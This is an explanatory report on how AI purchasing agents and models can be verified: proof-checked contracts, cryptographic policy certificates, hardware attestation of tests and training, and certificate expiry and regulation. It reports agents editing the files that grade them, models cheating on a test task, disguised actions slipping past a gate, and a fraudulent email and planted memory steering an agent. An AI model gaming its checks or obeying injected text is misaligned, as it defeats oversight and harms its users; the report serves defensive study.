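Suppose the contract limits the café owner's total spending to 5,000 euros and the bank may add a fee of up to 3%. The agent wants to pay 5,400 euros in two instalments of 2,700. It can prove that the first payment is safe, because the total can't exceed 2,781 euros. The second could bring the total to 5,562 euros, so the statement the agent needs to prove is false and no valid proof exists.

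Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract allows only hotels that a model chosen by both parties has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't complete the proof. It requests a rating and gets a 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the family's passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock rejects both the booking and this call without needing to detect the commission or the fraud.

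The proof shows that the clauses hold throughout the contract for any agent, including a malicious one. It assumes that the checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything that can happen, and that the Airlock runs as specified and blocks every other route to the outside world. A Lean version of the definitions and proofs is public, but nobody has yet evaluated whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough.

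### Turning a policy into an equation

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes a scheme in which an action comes with a proof that it complies with a policy, and the agent doesn't have to run in a sandbox. Whoever sets the policy writes it as a logical statement. A compiler turns the statement and the proposed action into a polynomial equation that holds only if the action complies. The agent, or a program working for it, produces a short cryptographic proof that it has data satisfying the equation. The recipient checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

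The translation represents truth as 0 and falsehood as any positive number. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, because squares are never negative, while a product is zero if any factor is zero.

Take the policy "the total t equals the price p plus the fee f, and the money goes to account 17 or account 23". Writing a for the account number, this becomes

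(t − p − f)² + (a − 17)²(a − 23)² = 0

With a price of 4,000 euros, a fee of 120, a total of 4,120 and account 17, the left side of the equation is zero, so the payment complies. If the agent reports a total of 4,100 instead, the left side is 400 and no valid proof exists. The spending limit adds another term, which is 0 if the total is below 5,001 euros and 1 otherwise.

The recipient doesn't have to repeat the agent's computation. The proof can also hide private data, such as the café owner's limit, as long as it refers to the limit she fixed beforehand.

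Gabbay's design is a proposal, and he has not yet built a working cryptographic system from it. He notes that a certificate wouldn't show that the policy is sensible or that the compiler has no bugs. Checking the equation also doesn't verify the figures in it. If the agent reports a fee of 20 euros and a total of 4,020, the equation holds even if the bank actually charged a fee of 120.

### Signed evidence for outside facts

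Someone other than the agent should supply the true fee. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, independent sources sign the facts on which a decision depends. The agent collects and passes on this evidence but has no power to carry out the action.

An agent that wants to release new software first tells the central hub, which issues a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence it needs. The testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner each sign their answer together with that identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, then applies a fixed rule. Every test must have passed, the tests must cover at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved the code with no comments left unresolved, and the scanner must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. If any condition fails or any answer is missing, the hub refuses.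 Otherwise, it releases the software itself or gives the agent permission for this action only.

For the café owner, the bank could sign the fee and the amount already spent, and the hub could make the payment. This is easier to build than an Airlock because the agent doesn't have to prove anything. A proof of concept exists. But someone has to work out in advance which facts make an action safe. A source can also sign a false statement, or a fact can change before the signed statement expires.

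The buyer and seller may still disagree later about what was ordered or delivered. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes that the buyer's organisation sign each request and its terms. The seller's organisation would then sign a record of the rules it applied, the result of each, and whether it carried out the request, refused it or passed it to a person. Each side would acknowledge the other's statement. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not an adopted standard, and it doesn't yet define a message format.

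### What these methods gain and what they miss

When a method controls the payment itself, the seller doesn't need to know how the developer trained the agent or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even an agent that a fraudster has taken over can't exceed the limit, as long as every payment has to go through the check. The seller instead has to trust the party that runs the check and the sources of its facts, which is easier because they do much less than a language model.

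The agent can still exceed the limit if its world model is wrong. Suppose it is about to pay 4,850 euros, and the world model assumes a bank fee of at most 3%. The total is then at most 4,995.50 euros, so the agent can prove that the payment is safe. If the bank has raised its fee to 4%, the café owner pays 5,044 euros, even though every step of the proof is correct.

The check also misses any harm that the rules don't cover. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The café owner's agent could buy a stolen espresso machine, or spend the budget on ten grinders she doesn't need, with complete evidence for each purchase. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* acknowledges that an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that each pass the check. An agreement can also hurt people who didn't sign it, for example if two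 sellers' agents use an enforceable contract to fix prices.

### Keeping the maximum price secret

Payments suit this kind of check because each has an amount, and the amounts can be added together. Secrecy is harder to check because any message to the seller could reveal the café owner's maximum of 4,200 euros.

In the travel example, the Airlock protects the family's passport by never showing its contents to the agent, which can book a trip without reading them. But the purchasing agent needs to know when a price is too high. A designer could give the maximum to a separate program that tells the agent only whether an offer is acceptable. The agent could still find the exact maximum by asking about 13 well-chosen prices, since each answer halves the range and 2¹³ is more than 5,000. Limiting the number of questions would protect the maximum better, but it would leave the agent with less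 information to bargain with.

The contract could instead require another language model to read every outgoing message and block any that reveals the maximum. The Airlock can guarantee that this judge approved each message, but not that the judge was right. Testing would have to measure how often it misses a hint. *Alignment Contracts* (Ciliberto et al., 2026) describes a related system whose formal guarantee also doesn't cover the meaning of permitted messages.

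Even a perfect judge of single messages could miss a leak that is spread over several. If the agent rejects 4,300 euros, then rejects 4,250, and then asks for time to think about 4,200, the seller can guess the agent's maximum price.

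## Can a training run or a test result be attested without revealing the model?

Payment checks cannot stop the purchasing agent from hinting at the café owner's maximum price, so people still have to rely on test results for that kind of behaviour. The vendor could remove doubts about a result by giving others the model so they can repeat the test, but the weights are its main asset, and anyone who has them can copy the product. Several methods let the vendor prove what happened in a test or training run while keeping the weights secret.

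### A signed score

The simplest method is for an issuer to test the agent and sign the score. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample credential for an agent that scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents. The score is the average of four marks: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a web shop, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The credential also links to the full report and includes a hash of the test data.

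Before signing, the issuer sends a test query to each of the agent's claimed tools, runs the benchmark, and checks which model the agent uses. For the model check, Xu and colleagues rely on a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's output that anyone can detect with a public key. The issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks for the pattern in the reply.

They assume that the issuer does all of this correctly. The seller has to assume this too, and also that the agent hasn't changed. The sample credential identifies the agent by an ID registered on a blockchain and contains no hash of its weights or prompt, so the signature stays valid even if the operator replaces either one.

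AgentDID includes a check at the time of the deal. The seller's side can ask the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash, all within a time limit. A correct reply shows that the agent is online and that its tools work. But a cheaper model could also pass, and the check doesn't test how the agent bargains.

### Replaying the training run

A relying party could check a training run by asking for a record of it and repeating parts of the training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the settings and data used at each step. A verifier picks some of the saved points, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept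 small deviations.

The verifier needs the saved weights, so this method doesn't keep the model secret. It also doesn't reliably catch forgers. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) says a dishonest developer can easily evade it and cites two later papers, including "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think".

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them, much as a hash does. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed model gets a given score on a given set of questions. To prove a training run, the developer also commits to the dataset and proves that training on it with the stated settings produces the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without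 trusting an issuer or a chip manufacturer.

The drawback is the amount of computation required, which rises steeply with the size of the model. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 result for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand parameters. One pass through 262,144 training records took 72 seconds, including the proof. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation needed to prove such training at 518 to 4,200 times that of the training itself.

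Proving the training of a neural network takes much longer. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG11, an image classifier with roughly 9 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. Newer systems may be faster, and researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs for language models' answers and fine-tuning. Chantasantitam and colleagues still regard the computation required as an obstacle to practical use.

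### Measuring inside protected hardware

The vendor can avoid most of this overhead by running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In Laminator, the TEE runs a script called a measurer. To attest a model's accuracy, the measurer hashes the model and the test data, runs the test, and hashes the result. The processor then signs these hashes together with a hash of the script. A verifier who has read the script, or trusts someone who has, knows which computation took place and what it produced without seeing the model's weights.

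Other measurers attest the make-up of a dataset (such as the proportion of women in it), a training run, or a single answer. A verifier can link these reports through the hashes they share. If a training report and an accuracy report contain the same model hash, the model with that accuracy was trained on the dataset identified in the training report.

Duddu and colleagues trained VGG11 this way in 311 minutes, of which hashing and signing took 1.2 seconds. Signing adds proportionally more time to single answers, since their smallest model produces one in a fraction of a millisecond and the processor takes almost 30 milliseconds to sign a report. They suggest having the processor certify a signing key once and then signing the answers with that key, which is much faster.

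Laminator uses an older type of TEE that works without a graphics processor (GPU), and this limits model size. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and training it on about 12,000 small photographs took almost 11 hours.

### An audit with secrets on both sides

An independent auditor may also need to keep its test questions secret, because a vendor that saw them in advance could train the model on the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which neither side has to show its files to the other.

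1. A TEE starts from a published software image, generates a key pair, and signs a report that includes the public key.
2. The vendor and the auditor each check the report. The vendor then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test program on the model in a sandbox, and the program outputs a single overall result.
4. The TEE signs the result together with the hashes of the model, program and questions, and publishes this statement in a public log.
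5. When a customer later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and checks its hash against the log. It then signs the prompt, the reply and the audit result together.

The last step shows the customer that the reply came from the model that took the test, which the AgentDID credential doesn't show. She can also keep the signed reply as evidence in case the model does something the audit should have caught. But she can't read the audit, so she has to trust the auditor and the regulator who approved it to have chosen sensible questions. The procedure also doesn't stop customers from extracting information about the weights through their prompts.

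Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in a TEE on Amazon's Nitro hardware. They had to compress its weights to 4 bits each to fit them into memory. The TEE handled 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU handled 202 per second at $0.12, which makes the TEE about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no TEE. If each simulated purchase took 2,000 tokens, a test of 3,000 purchases would take 38 days and cost about $350 in the TEE, compared with about 8 hours and $7 on the GPU.

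They expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. The parties would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer. A vendor could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that each customer can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the weights and the audit questions.

### What PAL\*M proves about a model

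PAL\*M brings Laminator's approach to large language models, and it defines precisely what "property" means. It starts from an operation, such as training a model, testing it or answering a prompt. The operation has inputs and outputs, and a property is a statement about how the three are related. For a test, the property is

score = Eval(M, T, D)

where M is the model, T is its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and D is the test data. The evidence consists of the hashes of M, T, D and the score, along with signed reports about the hardware. Similar definitions cover preparing a dataset, training, fine-tuning, compressing a model, and answering a prompt within a longer chat.

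Suppose a laboratory uses PAL\*M to run the purchasing agent through 3,000 simulated purchases and finds no overspending. The attested property is then

0 = CountOverspends(agent, scenarios)

This is a fact about a computation, but the seller wants to know whether the agent is likely to overspend when it deals with her. To infer that from the result, she would need to know that CountOverspends catches every way of overspending and that the scenarios resemble her sale. The attestation provides no evidence of either.

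Attesting a property of a model proves that someone carried out a stated measurement on that model, but not that the measurement captures the behaviour that matters. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. An attestation can prove that the developer ran a program for this method, but the program may have a bug that leaves people's data exposed.

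A model's test score can vary considerably with how it is measured, and a vendor could obtain a valid attestation for any of the resulting scores. In the results of Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed Llama model in the TEE correctly answered 51.4% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model, with room for longer inputs, correctly answered 58.9%. The developer's published figure is 66.7%, using prompts with five worked examples.

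In the property-based attestation of 2004, the hardware confirmed only the configuration, and an authority decided whether that configuration had a given property. PAL\*M's hardware also confirms that the measurement took place and gave the stated result, so the tester can't invent a score.

The tester can still repeat the test and publish only the best score. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss this problem for single answers. They suggest that the verifier publish random numbers that expire soon and must appear in the report, which leaves little time to try again. The verifier can also require a report that covers the whole chat.

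### Hashing a dataset that stays on disk

Training data for language models often doesn't fit in memory. The Pile, a widely used collection of text, takes up over 800 gigabytes. The training program therefore leaves the data on disk and reads the records in random order. The disk is outside the protected area, so the operator could pass an initial check and then change the data.

PAL\*M deals with this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. If it then combined the hashes in the usual way, one after another, the result would depend on the order, and two honest runs on the same data would give different results. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number q:

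H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Suppose q is 13 and three records have the hashes 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13, and the remainder is the same in whatever order the program reads the records. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 9, the product is 495 and the remainder is 1. With a prime as small as 13, a forger would soon find a replacement that gives the right remainder, so PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits.

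Each hash covers the record's position as well as its content. Otherwise, the operator could reorder the records without changing H, and the order of training data can affect how a model treats different groups. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. Dataset publishers usually provide an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M can also attest that that hash and H come from the same data.

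### One report for two chips

PAL\*M covers the GPU as well as the main processor. It uses an Intel processor that can isolate an entire virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. When the virtual machine starts, it sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The GPU supplies a signed report of its firmware and settings, which the virtual machine includes in its own measurements.

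After the operation, the processor signs a report that covers the virtual machine's software, the operation, the inputs and outputs, and a challenge that shows the report is recent. The verifier compares the hardware measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. If the operator connected an unprotected GPU, the GPU's report would be missing.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but two of their results are slightly higher, at 11.24% and 11.39%. They also divide the added time by the new total instead of the original time, which makes the overhead look smaller. In the slowest case, a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, or 13% longer. The baseline machine was already running in protected mode, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the protection itself.

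The relative overhead depends on how much computation a task involves compared with the hashing. With attestation, fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. Producing a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because PAL\*M had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. Calculating simple statistics for a large dataset took 577 minutes instead of 332, because hashing a record took more than half as long as processing it. The largest model trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

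PAL\*M's designers also used a program called Tamarin to check the exchange of messages for weaknesses. The check confirmed that an operator who controls the network, the disk and the rest of the host machine can't forge a report, assuming the hardware works as intended. PAL\*M doesn't defend against side channels or against an operator who blocks the attestation.

It also leaves out physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU or tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. This is a serious omission if the vendor runs the test on its own machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite TEE.fail, a 2026 paper that describes breaking TEEs by tapping that connection.

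### Which model wrote the answer?

The hardware measures the software at startup, and the measurer hashes the model when it loads. An attacker could later exploit a flaw in the software and replace the weights. Many services also keep several models in memory and use a router to choose between them. An attacker who manipulates the router could make a small, cheap model answer in place of the tested one.

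EVOLVE, a later system from the PAL\*M group, checks what happens while the model runs. Before deployment, a modified compiler routes almost every memory write, and every jump to an address computed at run time, through a monitor. The monitor allows only the requested model's code, and any library code it uses, to write to the area that holds the answer. It sets four flags to record whether the model started, whether it finished, whether a forbidden write occurred, and whether a forbidden jump occurred. The processor signs the flags together with the input and the answer, and a verifier accepts the answer only if all four flags have the expected values.

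Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on small classifiers. On average, a request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The largest model took up 29 megabytes, about a five-hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. EVOLVE can't yet protect a language model on a GPU because the monitor doesn't detect what the GPU writes. The researchers proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks are correct, but they didn't prove this for the whole monitor.

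| Method | What it proves | What the relying party trusts | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score (AgentDID) | An issuer vouched for this score | The issuer, and that the agent hasn't changed | The test, plus less than $1 in blockchain fees | No limit from the method |
| Proof-of-learning | Parts of a training record can be repeated | That the developer didn't forge the record | Repeating part of the training | Image classifiers |
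| Zero-knowledge proofs | A hidden model got this score, or came from this hidden dataset | The mathematics and the proof software | 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression; about 15 minutes per training step for VGG11 | About 9 million parameters for training; language models for answers |
| Laminator | A known script gave this result for this model and data | Intel and whoever reviewed the script | About 2% or less, except for single answers | 14.7 million parameters |
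| Attestable Audits | A secret audit gave this result, and this reply came from the audited model | The hardware manufacturer and the auditor | About 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| PAL\*M | This operation turned these inputs into these outputs | Intel, NVIDIA and whoever reviewed the script | Up to 13% more time for common operations | 8 billion parameters; 124 million for training from scratch |
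| EVOLVE | Only the requested model's code wrote this answer | Intel and the monitor | 1.07 to 2.13 times the time per request, on average | 29 megabytes |

### Attesting a test of a whole agent

The hardware prototypes attest tests of models, but the purchasing agent also has a prompt, tools and control software. A laboratory could add hashes of these to the report. The other side of the negotiation would be harder to attest. A test of bargaining needs a simulated seller, probably another language model with its own prompt, as well as listings, shipping quotes and a payment page.

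All of these affect the result, so they belong among the test's inputs. If the report left out the simulated seller's prompt, the vendor could instruct the seller to accept the first offer and never ask about the budget. The purchasing agent would then keep its maximum price secret in all 3,000 negotiations, and every signature and hash in the report would still be valid.

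## How long does an attestation stay true once the agent changes?

Suppose a laboratory tests the purchasing agent in March and records every component of the test. By June, when the café owner sends the agent to buy her espresso machine, the vendor has rewritten the prompt twice, the model provider has released a new version, and the agent has saved notes on forty purchases. The signature on the March report is still valid, but the seller has to decide how much of the report still applies to the agent.

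### What changes after the test

| What changes | Does a configuration hash change? | Does the earlier test result still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model version | Only if the weights are on the attested machine | Not without a new test |
| The system prompt | Yes, even for a spelling correction | Perhaps, but nobody can tell from the edit |
| Tools on the agent's machine | Yes, if the hash covers their code | Only if the change can't affect the behaviour tested |
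| A remote service behind a tool | No | Only if the service gives the same kind of answers |
| Stored memory | No, unless the hash includes it | Only for agents with similar memories |
| The text the agent reads while working | No | Only if the test included such text |

The operator may not know that the model has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, describes how providers test new versions by routing randomly selected users of live services to them. Neighbouring versions can behave quite differently. In peralice's single task that invited cheating, Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%, so a certificate based on the older version would have been very inaccurate for the newer one.

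Small edits to a prompt can also change how an agent behaves. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, summarises his earlier experiments on how well nine models obeyed constraints when he compressed the text they worked from. Compliance was worst at a middle level of compression, around 27 words, in 97.5% of the 81 conditions. A vendor who shortens a prompt to save money could therefore make the agent less obedient without removing any of its instructions.

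Remote services cause a different problem, which CERRE illustrates with a hypothetical hospital. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The alarm system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its vendor validated it on the old scores. The purchasing agent would have the same problem if an online price guide stopped including tax in its figures.

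Stored memory can change what an agent does while its weights and prompt stay the same. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) had three small open models choose actions for a series of tasks and refused the forbidden ones. They turned each model's record of refusals into a general rule, then gave the model that rule on tasks with forbidden actions it hadn't encountered before. The share of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for a Mistral model, from 43% to 26% for Qwen and from 55% to 43% for Phi.

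With only seven new tasks per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Rules drawn from scrambled records, which matched refusals to the wrong tasks, worked as well or better. The models had therefore probably become wary of a whole class of actions instead of learning a specific rule. Memory made these models more careful, but an agent whose notes record which hints closed a deal fastest could drift toward revealing the café owner's maximum price.

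If the agent saves text it reads during a negotiation, that text can also affect later purchases. For example, a seller who gets a false note into the agent's memory in May can influence a purchase from somebody else in June.

### Between the check and the sale

The seller can miss even a change that alters the hash if it happens after she checks. Suppose her software verifies the agent at 10:00, the operator replaces the prompt at 10:05, and the agent agrees to a price at 10:20. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap.

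An expiry date limits how long people can rely on an outdated certificate. Short lifetimes are practical for configuration claims because a processor can sign a new report in milliseconds, but renewing a claim about behaviour requires a new test. At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured, 3,000 simulated purchases in protected hardware would take 38 days on one machine, so a vendor that rewrites its prompt every week would need six machines to finish each test before the next rewrite.

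Revocation deals with changes that happen before a certificate expires. The issuer announces that the certificate no longer holds, and relying parties check for such announcements before they act. This only works if the issuer finds out about the change. An operator who has secretly swapped the prompt won't report it, and a model provider may not know which certificates depend on its model.

The seller can also repeat the check. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, a draft that Jiang and Wang submitted to the IETF in November 2025, proposes requirements for agents that keep a connection open for a long time. Before a high-impact operation, the other side must be able to get fresh evidence of the machine's state and of the agent's current model, tools and policies. The evidence must be tied to that connection, so that the operator can't pass on a report from a different machine.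 Getting it also shouldn't require a full new handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. The seller's software could then check the agent again just before closing the sale.

The draft expired on 17 May 2026, but the IETF's working group on the subject has adopted a document that includes its use case. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), the group's July draft, mentions an AI agent about to initiate a payment and says a relying party should be able to request new evidence periodically or on demand. It sets goals and leaves the protocol to later work. The timing of the check within a connection is still under discussion. Another IETF draft, *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), compares the benefits and limitations of attesting before, during and after the handshake. Only a check after the handshake can reveal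 a change in the middle of a negotiation.

Repeated checks shorten the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but Mihalcea acknowledges that they can't eliminate it. If the seller checks every ten minutes, an operator who swaps the prompt right after a check has almost ten minutes to use the new one. A check just before the sale reduces this to seconds. Ideally, the evidence would also show that any later change must follow a policy the seller accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees this. Frequent checks also reduce privacy, because an outside verifier learns each time that the two parties are still dealing with each other.

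Fresh evidence also helps little with the agent's memory. Jiang and Wang list "committed runtime context" among the things an attestation might cover, so the agent could report a hash of its notes. But the seller would have nothing to compare the hash with, because no laboratory has tested an agent with exactly those notes.

### Strict and tolerant issuers

If an issuer voids the certificate after any change, an agent that learns can't stay certified. The purchasing agent, for example, would lose its certificate after every deal if it saved a note each time. If the issuer tolerates changes, then after enough of them the certificate no longer describes the agent.

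The issuer could instead tolerate small changes in behaviour and void the certificate after large ones. A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses how to measure such changes to help decide when a modified model counts as a new one under EU law. An evaluator can compare the original and modified models' overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or rely on indirect measures of how the developer altered the model.

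These comparisons can disagree. Suppose the old and new versions of the purchasing agent each overspend in 3 of 1,000 simulated purchases, but in different ones. Their overall rates are the same, but six purchases turn out differently, and a seller whose offer resembles one of the three new failures is worse off. Direct comparison also requires running the test again, which the issuer hoped to avoid.

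### Certificates that lose value over time

Baxi takes the strict approach to changes in a model's weights. His design, the Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy, registers each agent with a hash of its architecture and weights, and changing either invalidates the certification until the agent passes a new audit. The audit scores how well the agent obeys constraints, resists fabricated claims and responds to challenges in ethical dilemmas. The agent's lowest-ranking result determines its permissions, which range from small pre-approved tasks, through contracts with other parties, to self-modification. An agent permitted to modify itself would therefore lose its certification as soon as it changed its own weights.

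The registration hash doesn't cover the prompt, the tools or the memory. For changes that it misses, Baxi relies partly on a formula that reduces every score as time passes:

effective score = e^(−λt) × certified score

Here t is the time since certification, and λ sets how fast the score falls. Suppose λ is 0.01 per day and the purchasing agent needs at least 0.6 on each test to make contracts. If its lowest score was 0.8, that score falls below 0.6 after 29 days. Even an agent with perfect scores has to take the tests again after 51 days.

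Random audits add a second safeguard. The probability of an audit rises with the time since the last one, and it rises faster for agents with more permissions. An agent that fails an audit drops immediately to the level its new scores allow.

The formula discounts certificates by age, whether or not the agent has changed. An agent whose operator replaced the prompt yesterday keeps 99% of its score, while an agent nobody has touched for two months loses 45%. Some reduction makes sense even for an unchanged agent, because sellers may have found new ways to manipulate it. The decline is exponential, so it is fastest at the start, although Baxi describes it as slow at first and then faster.

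### Fixed authority for an agent that learns

Qin and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Governed Individuation*. They leave weights, memory, skills and tool versions out of the agent's identity, and hash only what the operator has authorised: the agent's mandate, the things it must never do, and a ceiling on its authority. The system recomputes the hash each time the agent starts. The purchasing agent could change models and learn from every deal while its hash stayed the same. Raising its limit from 5,000 to 6,000 euros would change the hash and require the operator's signature, although tightening the limits requires no signature.

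A gate compares the effect of each proposed action with the ceiling. In the researchers' tests, the gate treated a change to the file used for grading as tampering even when the agent labeled the edit "update_value". The gate also has to check combinations of actions, because an operator may allow an agent to read a secret and to send data over the network but forbid it to send the secret.

Qin and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that an agent ever exceeds its authority:

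P(any action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the gate misjudges an action's effect during the run. The second is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and the third is the chance that someone substitutes a different policy with the same hash. The sum has no term for what the agent learns, because learning affects only what the agent proposes. The proof assumes that the learned parts of the agent can't alter the gate or the policy.

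The researchers tested this on two small models with software repair tasks. When they kept telling the ungoverned agents that their code was still failing, the agents often tried to edit the file that graded them. This happened in all 12 runs on each model's hardest task, and in 27% of runs across all tasks for one model and 31% for the other. With the gate in place, no forbidden edit went through.

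That result depends on the gate judging effects correctly, so the researchers also attacked it with 32 disguised actions. A list of forbidden names and intentions let 75% of them through. A gate that identified the file each action would reach let 25% through, and one that also followed the action as it ran let none through. By the 3/n rule, 32 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 9%, even if later attacks resemble these. Qin and colleagues don't claim to have a reliable gate for every kind of action, a problem they note is undecidable in general.

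An unchanged hash gives the seller evidence about what the agent is allowed to do. She would also need remote attestation of the gate, because an operator could publish the right hash without running the gate. Neither check makes the laboratory's March result on price secrecy more current, because this kind of gate can't identify which messages reveal the maximum price.

### Approval for changes in advance

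Some regulators of physical products now approve a range of future changes together with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to devices that use AI. It recommends that a manufacturer's plan for future changes describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed modifications without a new submission for each one.

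An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides a user through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

A plan for the purchasing agent might allow weekly prompt updates if each new version first completes 3,000 simulated purchases without overspending. The certificate would then rest on a process claim, that the vendor tests every version in the agreed way. The seller could ask for the signed result and check that it names the configuration she is dealing with. But suppose a vendor submits a new version every week for a year, and each one overspends on average once in 1,000 purchases. Each version would have only about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes during the year would be 93%.

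The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that buys coffee equipment probably isn't high-risk. Providers must put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". As CERRE explains, Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires the new assessment even if the same customer keeps using the modified system.

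Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128 of the Act, which explains the rule, the provider must also have assessed these changes at the time of the conformity assessment. A learning agent can therefore keep its certification only if its changes stay within the limits assessed beforehand.

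The FDA's guidance consists of recommendations for medical devices, whereas the AI Act is binding and covers many sectors. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to leave old systems as they are.

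Changes can be hard to classify, as CERRE shows with the example of a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to decide on promotions, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

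If the provider writes the original assessment broadly, it can cover more updates, but the provider then has to assess changes it hasn't yet made. After a substantial modification, EU guidance on product rules doesn't require the provider to repeat tests of aspects that the change didn't affect. That helps little with a new language model or prompt, because nobody can say in advance which aspects will be unaffected.

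An approved change can also cause problems outside the system that the plan covers. In CERRE's hospital example, the risk score's vendor had declared the recalibration in advance, so it probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The alarm system hadn't changed. Neither vendor would need a new assessment, even though the two systems together might now miss patients they would have caught before.

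## What happened when other industries certified processes and products?

The conformity assessments and change plans that regulators now apply to AI come from industries that have certified physical products for decades. Some certifiers in those industries examined how a firm worked, and others tested its products. Both approaches have failed on a large scale, and who paid the certifier often mattered as much as what it checked.

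### An approved quality system and the wrong silicone

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required PIP to get a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system and examined the implants' design file. The file specified medical-grade silicone, but in 2010 it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017).

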